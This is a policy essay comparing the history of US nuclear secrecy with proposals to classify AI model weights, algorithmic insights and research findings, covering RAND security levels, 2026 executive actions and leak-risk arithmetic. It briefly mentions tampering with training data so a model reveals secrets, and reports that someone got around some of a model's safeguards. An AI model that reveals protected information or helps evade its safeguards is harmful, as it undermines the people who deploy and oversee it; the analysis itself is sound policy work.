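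Keeping the size of the nuclear stockpile secret led officials to keep other information secret too. In 1947 David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, would not write the number of assembled bombs in a document for the president and recited it from memory. The number was sensitive because the country had very few bombs. It became less sensitive as the stockpile grew into the tens of thousands, but the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) describes how officials kept protecting anything that might help someone estimate it, including the cost of a weapon, the power levels of reactors and the flow of materials between plants. This use of the mosaic argument kept the public from debating both the weapons and the pollution from the plants.

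### The Progressive case

In 1979 The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government argued that his article was Restricted Data anyway, and a federal judge blocked publication for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The magazine then published the article.

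The courts dismissed the case as moot, as Wikipedia's *Born secret* notes, so no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's own deductions secret. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. A lawsuit shows readers that an outsider's guess is close enough to worry officials. This is a particular problem for secrets about nature, because anyone can guess at them and the government's reaction helps show which guesses are good.

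By 1979 five countries had tested hydrogen bombs, so Morland revealed little to the largest nuclear powers. But the general public had not seen the design in print until his article appeared, 28 years after American scientists found it. Secrecy can keep information from the public for decades even when rival states learn it quickly.

### Secrecy in laser fusion

In laser fusion, a pulse of laser light compresses a tiny pellet of hydrogen until the hydrogen fuses. The research aims to produce cheap energy, but it overlaps with weapons research. In one approach, called indirect drive, the lasers heat a metal cavity, which gives off X-rays that crush the pellet. A hydrogen bomb uses X-rays from an atomic explosion in a similar way.

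John Nuckolls, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, started calculating small fusion explosions in 1960. He wrote many classified memos about them, and for about a decade only cleared people could read his ideas. In 1970 he asked the Atomic Energy Commission to release the simplest version, in which light strikes a bare droplet directly. He argued that it used no cavity and revealed neither weapon designs nor secret manufacturing methods. The commission agreed, and his group published in Nature in 1972. Nuckolls (2007), in *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*, called the release a major contribution because it let laboratories in many countries work on the problem. He was praising his own proposal, but he had no general objection to secrecy.

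Keith Brueckner, a university physicist who had once consulted at Los Alamos, reached similar ideas in the late 1960s while working on a grant from the commission. *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) records his account. In 1969 the commission told Brueckner that his work was classified and he had to stop. He and a private company, KMS, then needed its permission to continue. According to Scienceline (2015), the government thought he was using what he had learned as a contractor to make a profit. Brueckner told Wellerstein that he had not known of Livermore's work, though he accepted that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb had influenced his designs. In 1972 he was upset to see Nuckolls's group publish things the rules had kept him from saying.

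Brueckner remembered the delay as only a few months and the commission as reasonable, although Wellerstein noted that letters from the time give a different impression. KMS also underestimated the laser energy it would need by a factor of about a thousand. Openness might not have corrected this mistake, because Livermore's own estimates under ideal conditions were similarly low.

The cavity approach, or indirect drive, stayed mostly secret until December 1993. By then the policy was hard to defend. The CIA's *Science and Weapons Review* (1993) reported that the countries with nuclear weapons classified most research on indirect drive, while Japan had an extensive programme using it. Japanese scientists had published details of their pellets for years, but American scientists could not discuss their own with foreign colleagues, and the Energy Department had sometimes forbidden them to attend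 conferences. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that the department admitted foreign researchers were in many cases publishing results that Americans had found earlier and kept secret.

Officials took more than three years to agree on the release. The industry newsletter that carried *Renewable Energy Groups Covet Fusion's Budget* reported that the Energy Department's classification officials had for years been willing to relax the rules, but non-proliferation officials at the State Department resisted. The Energy Department said that the classified share of the research fell from 70 percent to 20 percent. Steve Dean, who led the newsletter's parent association, called the 70 percent figure a "gross exaggeration" and thought the department had overstated how much it released.

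The United States kept its lead in laser fusion despite secrecy. Livermore had the world's most powerful fusion laser in 1994, and that laser's successor was the first to ignite a pellet, in 2022. Whether the field would have moved faster in the open is unknown. The government declassified magnetic fusion, a different method, in the late 1950s. A physicist who had heard secret seminars on it at Los Alamos recalled in Inference that the Russians turned out to have more to teach the Americans than the other way round. Neither side could tell who was ahead while both kept their work secret.

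### The Seitz task force

The strongest official criticism of technical secrecy came from people who had built their careers on secret work. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, issued a report by a task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz. The task force's nine members included Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb and a founder of Livermore. They had to estimate how long classified information would stay unknown to potential enemies.

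They guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for about five years on average, allowing for both spying and independent discovery, and advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year when the information was vital. They also thought that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work. They considered secrecy much better at stopping "restrained friends" and incompetents than a determined adversary.

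Against this short benefit they set the harm at home. Classifying technical information, they wrote, "may easily do far more harm than good" by stifling critical discussion and review and by frustrating researchers. They offered three examples:

- the American lead in microwave electronics and computers grew greatly after the government released its wartime research in 1946;
- work on civilian reactors sped up once the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s;
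- transistors developed quickly through essentially open research.

These examples are suggestive, but each field also had eager customers and government money, and the task force did not compare them with similar fields that stayed closed. It called its five-year estimate a guess. As evidence that secrecy had gained little time, it noted that neither Britain nor China was "long delayed" in building hydrogen weapons. The United States tested its first in 1952, Britain in 1957 and China in 1967. China's test came fifteen years after the American one, a long delay by most standards, but less than three years after China's own first atomic bomb. The task force's estimate therefore fits a capable state already working on the problem better than it fits other countries.

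The task force thought the Pentagon could cut the amount of classified technical information by as much as 90 percent. It wanted research and early development to be generally open, with secrecy starting near the "blueprint" stage, when engineers settle the detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques. It also wanted most classified documents to become public within one to five years. Applying the dilution claim to science, it argued that the remaining secrets could then get "much more thoughtful and effective control". The members also saw frequent leaks as a sign that Americans had limited respect for the secrecy rules, and thought a smaller system would be easier to respect and enforce.

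They also said that secret laboratories were finding it harder to hire the best scientists, partly because the work cut scientists off from the judgement of their peers. Counts of documents and clearances miss this harm. One member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. Secrecy was not the only cause, since the Vietnam War was also putting scientists off military work. But any classified field faces this problem, because the government must either clear everyone who could contribute, which increases the number of possible leakers, or do without some of them.

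### Keeping basic research open

The argument resumed in the early 1980s, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American science from journals, conferences and universities. In August 1982 Pentagon objections led researchers to withdraw about a hundred papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was already studying the question and reported that autumn.

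The Corson report agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but found that very little of it came through open scientific communication and far more through espionage and legal and illegal trade. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these tests: it was moving quickly from science to application, had direct military uses or involved production techniques, would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit, and was unavailable from countries with looser controls. Japan's published pellets would have failed the last test. The panel depended on what intelligence agencies knew about Soviet collection, so it could have missed some losses. More broadly, it argued that the country gained more security from staying ahead technologically than from secrecy.

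In 1985 President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, not industrial development, design or production. Under the directive, the government should leave such research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, agencies must use formal classification instead of vaguer limits on publication. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy after the attacks of September 2001.

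Agencies can still classify basic research under the directive, but they must decide openly to do so and accept the paperwork. The directive also exempts statutory restrictions, including those in the Atomic Energy Act, so Restricted Data stayed born classified.

### High fences around narrow areas

The Energy Department, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets, began to question the classification system after the Cold War. Its *Classification Policy Study* (1993) described itself as the first fundamental review of nuclear classification since 1946. Interviews across the department found an "almost universal belief" that staff had too much material to protect, and the study concluded that this made it harder to protect the sensitive material. This supports the dilution claim, but the evidence is what people guarding nuclear secrets believed, not any measured loss.

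In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret. She also asked the National Research Council for advice, and the council's report, *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning very strict security for a few sharply defined subjects and little or none for the rest. It advised the department to presume that nuclear information was unclassified unless someone could identify a reason for secrecy, which would reverse the born-classified rule. It also said officials should weigh the disadvantages of secrecy and consider whether the information was already public. The report relied partly on the department's interviews and on Congress's statement that fewer secrets would be better kept, so it repeats those sources more than it confirms them.

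O'Leary's full review began in February 1995 under Albert Narath, the president of Sandia National Laboratories. The department called it the first top-to-bottom review since a committee under Richard Tolman went through the wartime records, overlooking its own study from two years before. Seven working groups of cleared experts examined the department's rules, which filled more than 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones. They recommended releasing information on 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly. They also found that the born-classified approach encouraged overclassification, and asked Congress to limit Restricted Data to information the energy secretary designates.

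Some of the rules contradicted each other. Virtually all information on processing tritium, a form of hydrogen used in both weapons and fusion research, was classified at weapons plants, but guides for the fusion programme had released much of it. The department also classified the fact that some materials were present at particular sites, which complicated waste disposal so much that staff found it difficult to follow the rules exactly.

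The review also sorted information by how well secrecy can protect it. Plans and intentions are the easiest to protect because an adversary can get them only by stealing them, while facts of nature are the hardest because a skilled investigator can discover them independently. Technical methods fall in between, since there may be several ways to do the same thing, and a rival may search for a long time or stumble on a better one. This explains why the Seitz task force wanted to protect manufacturing techniques more than research, even though both count as scientific information.

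The reforms did not last well. In 1997 an advisory panel again urged the department to support a law requiring a deliberate decision before nuclear information became secret (SEAB 1997), but Restricted Data is still born classified. Speakers at a later meeting held by Harvard's Belfer Center generally agreed that allegations of Chinese spying had nearly halted the department's progress towards openness. Aftergood, who watched O'Leary's initiative closely, concluded that the choice of leader matters more than the wording of policy. Nobody could reverse her releases, but her successors behaved more like her predecessors than like her.

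### How much secrecy slowed the spread of the bomb

Defenders of nuclear secrecy can point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. The Energy Department's reviewers made the more modest claim that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a country from getting a first, simple weapon, though it can add significantly to the cost and time of developing advanced ones.

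Two cases support them. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The designs helped Pakistan build a bomb, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The information was worth guarding because it saved these countries so much work. In the 1980s Iraq tried to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that the United States had abandoned and declassified. The reviewers warned that a technology obsolete by American standards can still be useful to a country starting from nothing, which is a good reason not to release nuclear information simply because it is old.

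But the physical obstacles were large too. The historian Michael Gordin, whom Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues quote, noted that the Soviet Union's epoxies, washers and solder differed from American ones, so its engineers had to measure the properties of their own materials even where they had full American details. Producing plutonium or enriched uranium also takes large plants and years of work. Treaties, alliances and export controls have discouraged many countries from trying.

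In an experiment between 1964 and 1967, Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets to design an atomic bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, though they did not have to make the plutonium or build the device. As far as is publicly known, no country has obtained enough material for a bomb, kept trying to build one, and failed because it lacked a design. If that record is complete, nuclear secrecy probably did the most good by protecting the methods of producing that material, which were a small part of what the Atomic Energy Act made secret.

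## What there is to keep secret in AI and how it is controlled now

People who propose classifying AI may mean any of model weights, algorithmic insights or research findings. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model. Algorithmic insights are know-how about building and training models. Research findings include the results of tests for safety and misuse. Like nuclear secrets, the three differ in how hard they are to reproduce and to guard.

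### Three kinds of secret

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American research organisation, focuses on weights for this reason. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

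The weights of a leading model are easier to protect because the file is so large. Leading models take up terabytes, and a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy out at one gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the file to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about three months. Few people need to read the file, since staff and customers can send requests to the model without access to the weights. But the company has to keep the model online for its customers, so it cannot store the weights only offline.

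A model's weights may not give their owner a lead for long. The lawyer Forrest (2026) expected in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that other developers would soon match the most powerful models. The danger from a model can last longer than its lead, because a model that finds flaws in software can still find them after a better model exists. If the developer publishes the weights, they can no longer be kept secret.

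Algorithmic insights are often far smaller. In RAND's second study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) divide them into three groups. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data, improve training. Others improve a model after its main training, for example by teaching it from people's ratings of its answers. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or better at using what it has learned. An insight may be a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, or a trick that a researcher can explain in a few sentences. Small insights can be the most valuable. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

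Researchers, engineers and executives hold these insights in their heads, code, notes and messages, and take some with them when they change jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness (2024) that thousands of people at the leading laboratories had access to the most important ones. By then the laboratories had largely stopped publishing their advances.

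Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power for the same result. A new method stops giving its developer this advantage when someone else rediscovers it or finds a better one, which can take weeks or years.

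Developers hold most research findings, but outside evaluators and government testers hold some too. How long a finding stays sensitive depends on its content. A list of unrepaired software flaws is dangerous until the owners fix them. Test questions are useful until developers see them and can train their models to pass. Publishing a general result, such as that a model can find serious flaws unaided, warns defenders but also shows rivals what is possible. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in every operating system and browser, but it kept the model from general release and gave access to selected organisations that run or supply critical infrastructure.

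### RAND's security levels for weights

RAND's first study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. It sorted attackers into five categories by the resources they could put into one operation and defined a security level to match each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
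| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders belong at the third level of attacker, despite having little money, because of their access. The most capable states can mount operations at the fourth level more than a hundred times a year. RAND cautiously described the highest security level as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

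These levels let people discuss security without classifying anything. A company can say it aims for level 3, and an outsider can ask whether it has the corresponding measures. The levels do not specify which models need which protection, and they rest on experts' pooled estimates, since RAND did not test any company's defences. The threat is real, as at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly when RAND wrote.

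### Protecting what people know

RAND's second study applies the same five levels to insights. Its researchers held a workshop in May 2025 with twenty experts in AI and security, then conducted interviews and searched the literature. The experts judged which attacks each kind of attacker could carry out and which defences would help. The researchers then raised or lowered the requirements where the defences seemed too weak or too strong.

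They listed 44 ways to steal insights, most of which also apply to weights. Five of the six new ones involve people or surveillance: former employees, drawing secrets out in conversation, reading over someone's shoulder, and spying on a workplace from inside or outside. In the sixth, an attacker tampers with training data so that a model later reveals insights.

The experts worried most about human sources, including staff who let something slip at a conference or a party. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and departing employees, since these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes. A newer risk comes from internal AI tools, such as a coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase and may show users material from projects they are not supposed to know about.

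Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments, which divide information among separate groups, as the main defence:

- At level 1, nearly all the measures are the same as for weights.
- At level 2, companies add encrypted devices, training, exit procedures and an informal need-to-know rule.
- At level 3, they label information by sensitivity, give compartments names and access lists, monitor staff for signs of insider threats and ban personal devices from research.
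- At level 4, they isolate research networks, separate compartments cryptographically, restrict foreign travel and require staff to report relationships.
- At level 5, staff need government-style vetting for certain insights, work only in shielded facilities and may live on site. Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

By level 3, a company has something like a private classification system, with labels, need-to-know rules and access lists, but no statute or official stamp. The researchers thought a company could reach that level and still look like an ordinary business. The top two levels would change how it operates and might require government help. The last rule would be especially hard on AI research, where one person often has to combine ideas from several areas, much as Oppenheimer's scientists did at Los Alamos.

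Some computer security specialists doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most experts from the intelligence agencies considered them essential for protection against a state. Few disputed that strict measures would work better or that they would slow research, but the experts disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify slower research.

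The value of stolen AI secrets also depends on who steals them. Stolen weights are useful at once, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A thief who has these can use the method in every later model. The study therefore considers some insights more valuable than any single model, but it takes no position on which ones to protect. It notes that spreading an insight can also do good, and that whether the good outweighs the harm is "highly contested".

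### The proposals to classify

Aschenbrenner argued for government-grade secrecy in 2024. He thought stolen weights would matter little until models became far more powerful, but companies were already developing the ideas behind those models, so the ideas needed protection at once. He estimated that such ideas improved computing efficiency about tenfold every two years, so keeping them from China could be worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold.

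Aschenbrenner believed that only dozens of people needed the key details of any one breakthrough, and that a laboratory could vet and monitor that many. Trading firms, without government classification, keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But those firms are not usually a foreign state's highest priority. To protect against such a state, Aschenbrenner wanted security clearances, isolated data centres and research confined to the secure rooms used for top-secret intelligence. He argued that only the government had the necessary expertise and the power to threaten leakers with prison. He admitted that the government's record was imperfect, and his own list of successful espionage included the theft of 22 million of its clearance files.

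He answered the objection about speed by arguing that a company loses if it slows down alone, but the country gains if all of them do. He wrote that working at 90 percent of full speed and keeping the results is better than losing everything to theft. This is sound if security slows progress by about a tenth, but he gave that figure as an illustration rather than an estimate. RAND's experts expected the strictest measures to reshape whole organisations, and the comparison changes if researchers work at half speed. The argument also assumes that nearly everything would be stolen without the added security.

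Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but the prediction is hard to check because theft of know-how may leave no trace. A Chinese developer with a similar method could have stolen it, read about it or found it independently. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched leading American models on several tests while reporting that it used far less computing power, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to algorithmic innovations. They add that DeepSeek's reported training budget of $5.6 million left out earlier research.

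Even if the government accepted the case for secrecy, it would need legal authority to impose it. The ordinary classification order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which leaves out most of what a private laboratory discovers with its own money. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how Congress could go further without losing in court. They expect the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech to protect training algorithms but not weights, because engineers write, discuss and teach algorithms, while weights are machine instructions that people cannot read as an argument. A federal appeals court drew a similar line in the 1990s between the readable source code of an encryption program and its machine-readable form. On this view, the government would have more freedom to restrict weights than algorithmic insights, although the insights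 are harder to guard.

A ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Marking a paper secret would not be enough, because the government would have to persuade a court to block its publication. In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet shown any destructive power that the government could use as evidence. Claude Mythos Preview's success at finding software flaws would now help the government's case, but a judge would still want to know what harm a particular paper would do. The constitutional limits are probably weaker for employees with security clearances, who agree to keep secrets in return for access.

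Mark and Scher think a system of government approval for releasing models would have a better chance. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Both policies would require a new law.

Existing law may already classify some AI models that contain nuclear information. Nuclear information that counts as Restricted Data is classified from its origin, whoever produces it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that if a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon, its weights could be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the information. This would apply most clearly to models with published weights, because users can extract whatever the weights contain. If a company keeps the weights and filters the answers, perhaps only the blocked answers would be secret.

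The facts need not have come from secret documents. In The Progressive's case the government objected to a combination of facts that were individually public, and an AI model could produce such combinations. Criminal liability requires intent to harm the United States or reason to believe the information will be used to harm it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court might treat a company's own warnings about nuclear risks as evidence that it had such reason, which would penalise companies for being candid. They want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure for testing models.

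Zhang and Henderson's reading of the law is plausible but untested, and the Progressive case concerned an article that anyone could read, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers. They also suggest that only the weights attributable to nuclear information might be secret, but a developer may be unable to separate these from the rest. They end by doubting that restricting information is the right approach, and suggest concentrating on later steps towards a weapon.

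Commentary in 2026 has addressed both how to protect AI models and whether to classify the rules for testing them. *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, in the trade publication OODA Loop, argues that models deserve as much attention as classified weapons systems. A company could meet that standard with strong security and no classification. In *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commentator called it "egregious" to classify the details of a supposedly voluntary testing system. The commentator argued that the public and laboratory employees have a right to know how it works, and that most of those employees have no clearances. Someone could accept this objection to secret rules and still want model weights kept secret.

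### What the government did in 2026

President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order states that it creates no power to require a licence.

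The order therefore makes some research findings secret, namely tests and thresholds, and leaves weights and insights with the companies. Secret tests have the advantage that developers cannot train their models to pass them, but a developer without access to the threshold cannot tell in advance whether its model will cross it. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials.

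Three days later Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told defence and intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology by sharing intelligence about threats, assisting with staff vetting and strengthening data centres. The help also covers defence against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a company's model. Officials were also to plan computing facilities with high security requirements. RAND had thought companies might need this kind of help to reach the top two levels.

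The same memorandum is meant to give national security staff the best models without delay, and to create exchanges through which agencies can share models across separate secure networks. Each network that holds a copy of the weights is another place to guard. The government also depends on technology it did not build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes national security agencies as no longer in control of the core technology.

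The most forceful action came under export-control law. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations. On June 12 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended the models for everyone and did not restore them until July 1. News reports said someone had found a way around some of the safeguards.

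Export controls restrict access by nationality rather than by clearance or need-to-know. They also fit AI models awkwardly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that a Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The June action restricted the use of running models but did not place their weights under any system of official secrecy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. That criticism of the procedure is fair whether or not the danger was real.

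Officials finished the framework of rules for the voluntary system by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in September. The order required secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework, so withholding the framework was an additional choice.

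Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for them, while a small one has to guess. The Center for American Progress (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

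The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the government's secret AI evaluation framework. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it made with the group that month.

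The government may also be publishing less about the models themselves. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays an account from unnamed sources that the administration told a Commerce Department body to stop publishing its evaluations of leading models. Ending publication is simpler than classifying a report because nobody has to identify the damage that release would cause.

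### Company secrets and official ones

Companies make most of the decisions about what to keep secret in AI. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment published in November 2026 omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it redacted on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Evidence about the pace of research can reveal how a company does that research, so it may be hard to publish findings that matter to the public without also helping rivals. Official secrecy has procedures for challenges and appeals, but outsiders have none for a company's redactions.

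Company secrets also leak. Fortune revealed the existence of the Mythos models at the end of March 2026, before Anthropic had publicly mentioned them.

OpenAI's weights, a commercial secret, are already installed on a classified network at Los Alamos. The network's rules protect that copy but not the copies in OpenAI's own data centres. Installing a commercial model on a classified network does not by itself make it an official secret. If an agency trained a model further on secret files, however, the new weights would presumably be classified, just as a document drawing on classified sources is.

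Neither the executive order nor the published part of the memorandum classifies any company's weights or research. But Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum within 90 days, and outsiders cannot check what it covers. If Zhang and Henderson are right about Restricted Data, some weights could already be classified without any official deciding to classify them.

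## Would classifying AI wholesale repeat the failures

The June 2026 executive order made the government's tests of AI cyberattack skills secret, and officials are now considering secrecy for a whole branch of research. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency may require clearances for people who use AI to study cryptography, and may ask to see their findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work in the field. Cryptography is close to a best case for such rules, because the damage from a broken code is easy to describe and the agency knows the subject well. Classifying AI wholesale would extend the same treatment to model weights, algorithmic insights and research findings on every subject. These differ so much that the dilution, respect and spread claims need to be tested separately for each.

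### How many secrets there would be

Overclassification usually starts with a doubtful judgement, such as whether an enemy could learn anything from a delivery schedule. Classifying model weights requires few such judgements. It is clear whether a file is a copy of the model, people don't paste parts of it into emails and slides, and one decision can cover it for as long as the model is dangerous. This is the best reason to think that classifying weights would not lead to overclassification, as it did with the Pentagon's paperwork.

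A classification guide would still have to say which versions and derivatives of a model are classified. A company saves many intermediate versions while training a model, then makes compressed copies, versions adapted for particular customers, and smaller models trained on the large one's answers.

The guide would also need a threshold for which models are dangerous enough to classify, and that threshold would become outdated. If the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance kept halving every eight months, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for 2012 to 2023, the same capability would take a sixty-fourth of the computing power after four years. Unless officials raised the threshold, it would gradually cover models built by small companies and university groups. Even then, the government would have to protect thousands of secret files rather than millions of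 documents.

Classifying insights would produce secrets on a much larger scale, because people use an insight by writing about it and building it into code. Suppose 1,000 researchers at a company each write 20 messages, notes or code changes a day that draw on a classified method. Over 250 working days they would make 5 million derivative decisions, about a tenth of the number the whole federal government reported for 2017.

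AI tools would add to the total. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI. A person would have to check the marking on all this code, or software would apply a default one. Default markings on Pentagon emails produced errors in every message that inspectors checked.

The guides behind these markings would be out of date within months. The government's last two rounds of guide reviews were about five years apart. If computing needs kept halving every eight months, they would fall about 180-fold in five years, so a guide left unchanged for that long would protect many methods that leading developers had abandoned.

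Some insights do last. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and language models still rely on its attention mechanism. Few people could have predicted that, which is a reason to classify new methods broadly at first. But the same uncertainty would make officials reluctant to release them later.

Research findings vary more in how clearly they need protection. A list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software is short, obviously dangerous and soon obsolete, so the people handling it know exactly what to protect. Most findings are harder to judge. A model's score on one chemistry test reveals almost nothing, but a few hundred scores might show a rival which changes in training worked. An official who accepted this mosaic argument would classify nearly every test result, much as nuclear officials once classified the power levels of reactors.

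### Whether staff would take the markings seriously

Most people who handle a model's weights can see why the file needs guarding. They would stop seeing why if anyone could download an equally capable model, so classifying weights risks eroding respect for secrecy mainly when the classification outlasts the model's lead.

AI researchers would notice needless secrecy about insights sooner than most staff with security clearances, since they read what their competitors publish. American laser-fusion scientists were once in this position, barred from discussing what Japanese scientists were publishing. A rival AI lab could publish an equivalent method within weeks, and a researcher who still had to lock up notes on it would have good reason to doubt the next classification marking too. That doubt would matter most for rules that are hard to enforce, such as not discussing work at a party.

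The June export-control order against Anthropic suggests how this could happen. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company was complying, but that the flaws found with the technique in question were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, and the government may have known more than it revealed. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the people obeying it could not judge whether the danger was real. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders could not judge either.

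On the other hand, AI researchers often have a motive for secrecy that a navy clerk lacks. Many own shares that could lose value if a competitor got their company's methods, so they may guard a secret whatever they think of its marking. Classification would add the threat of prison, but it would also give the same marking to methods the company no longer cared about, which might make the valuable ones harder to recognise.

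Safety findings create a different risk. An employee who thinks the public should know about a dangerous failure may leak the finding because it is important, as Snowden leaked what he knew about surveillance. Heavier penalties might deter some of these leaks, but they would also deter warnings the public needed.

### How many people would hold them

The spread claim depends on how many people have access to each secret. If everyone who knows an important insight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year is 9.5 percent with 100 holders and 95 percent with 3,000. To bring the larger group's risk down to 9.5 percent, vetting would have to cut each person's rate thirtyfold, to about 1 in 30,000.

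Vetting is very unlikely to achieve that. If half of all losses come from stolen passwords and careless talk, vetting that caught every future traitor would only halve the rate, and 3,000 holders would still face a 78 percent risk. The starting rate of 0.001 is a guess. At the rates Grimes estimated from exposed scandals, the yearly risk with 3,000 holders would be between 1 and 52 percent. But the thirtyfold figure does not depend on the guess, because it is the ratio of the two groups' sizes.

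Classification would start from a group much larger than 100. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness counted thousands of people with access across the leading laboratories in 2024. If 2,000 people at a company can read its methods today, the yearly risk at the same loss rate is 86 percent. If classification cut the group to 300 cleared staff, the risk would fall to 26 percent.

Others would also need access, including contractors, engineers who maintain the cloud servers, and agency staff who review the work. If there were 700 of them, the group would grow to 1,000 and the risk to 63 percent, still lower than today's. In this example, classification would widen access only if more than 1,700 outsiders joined the 300 staff.

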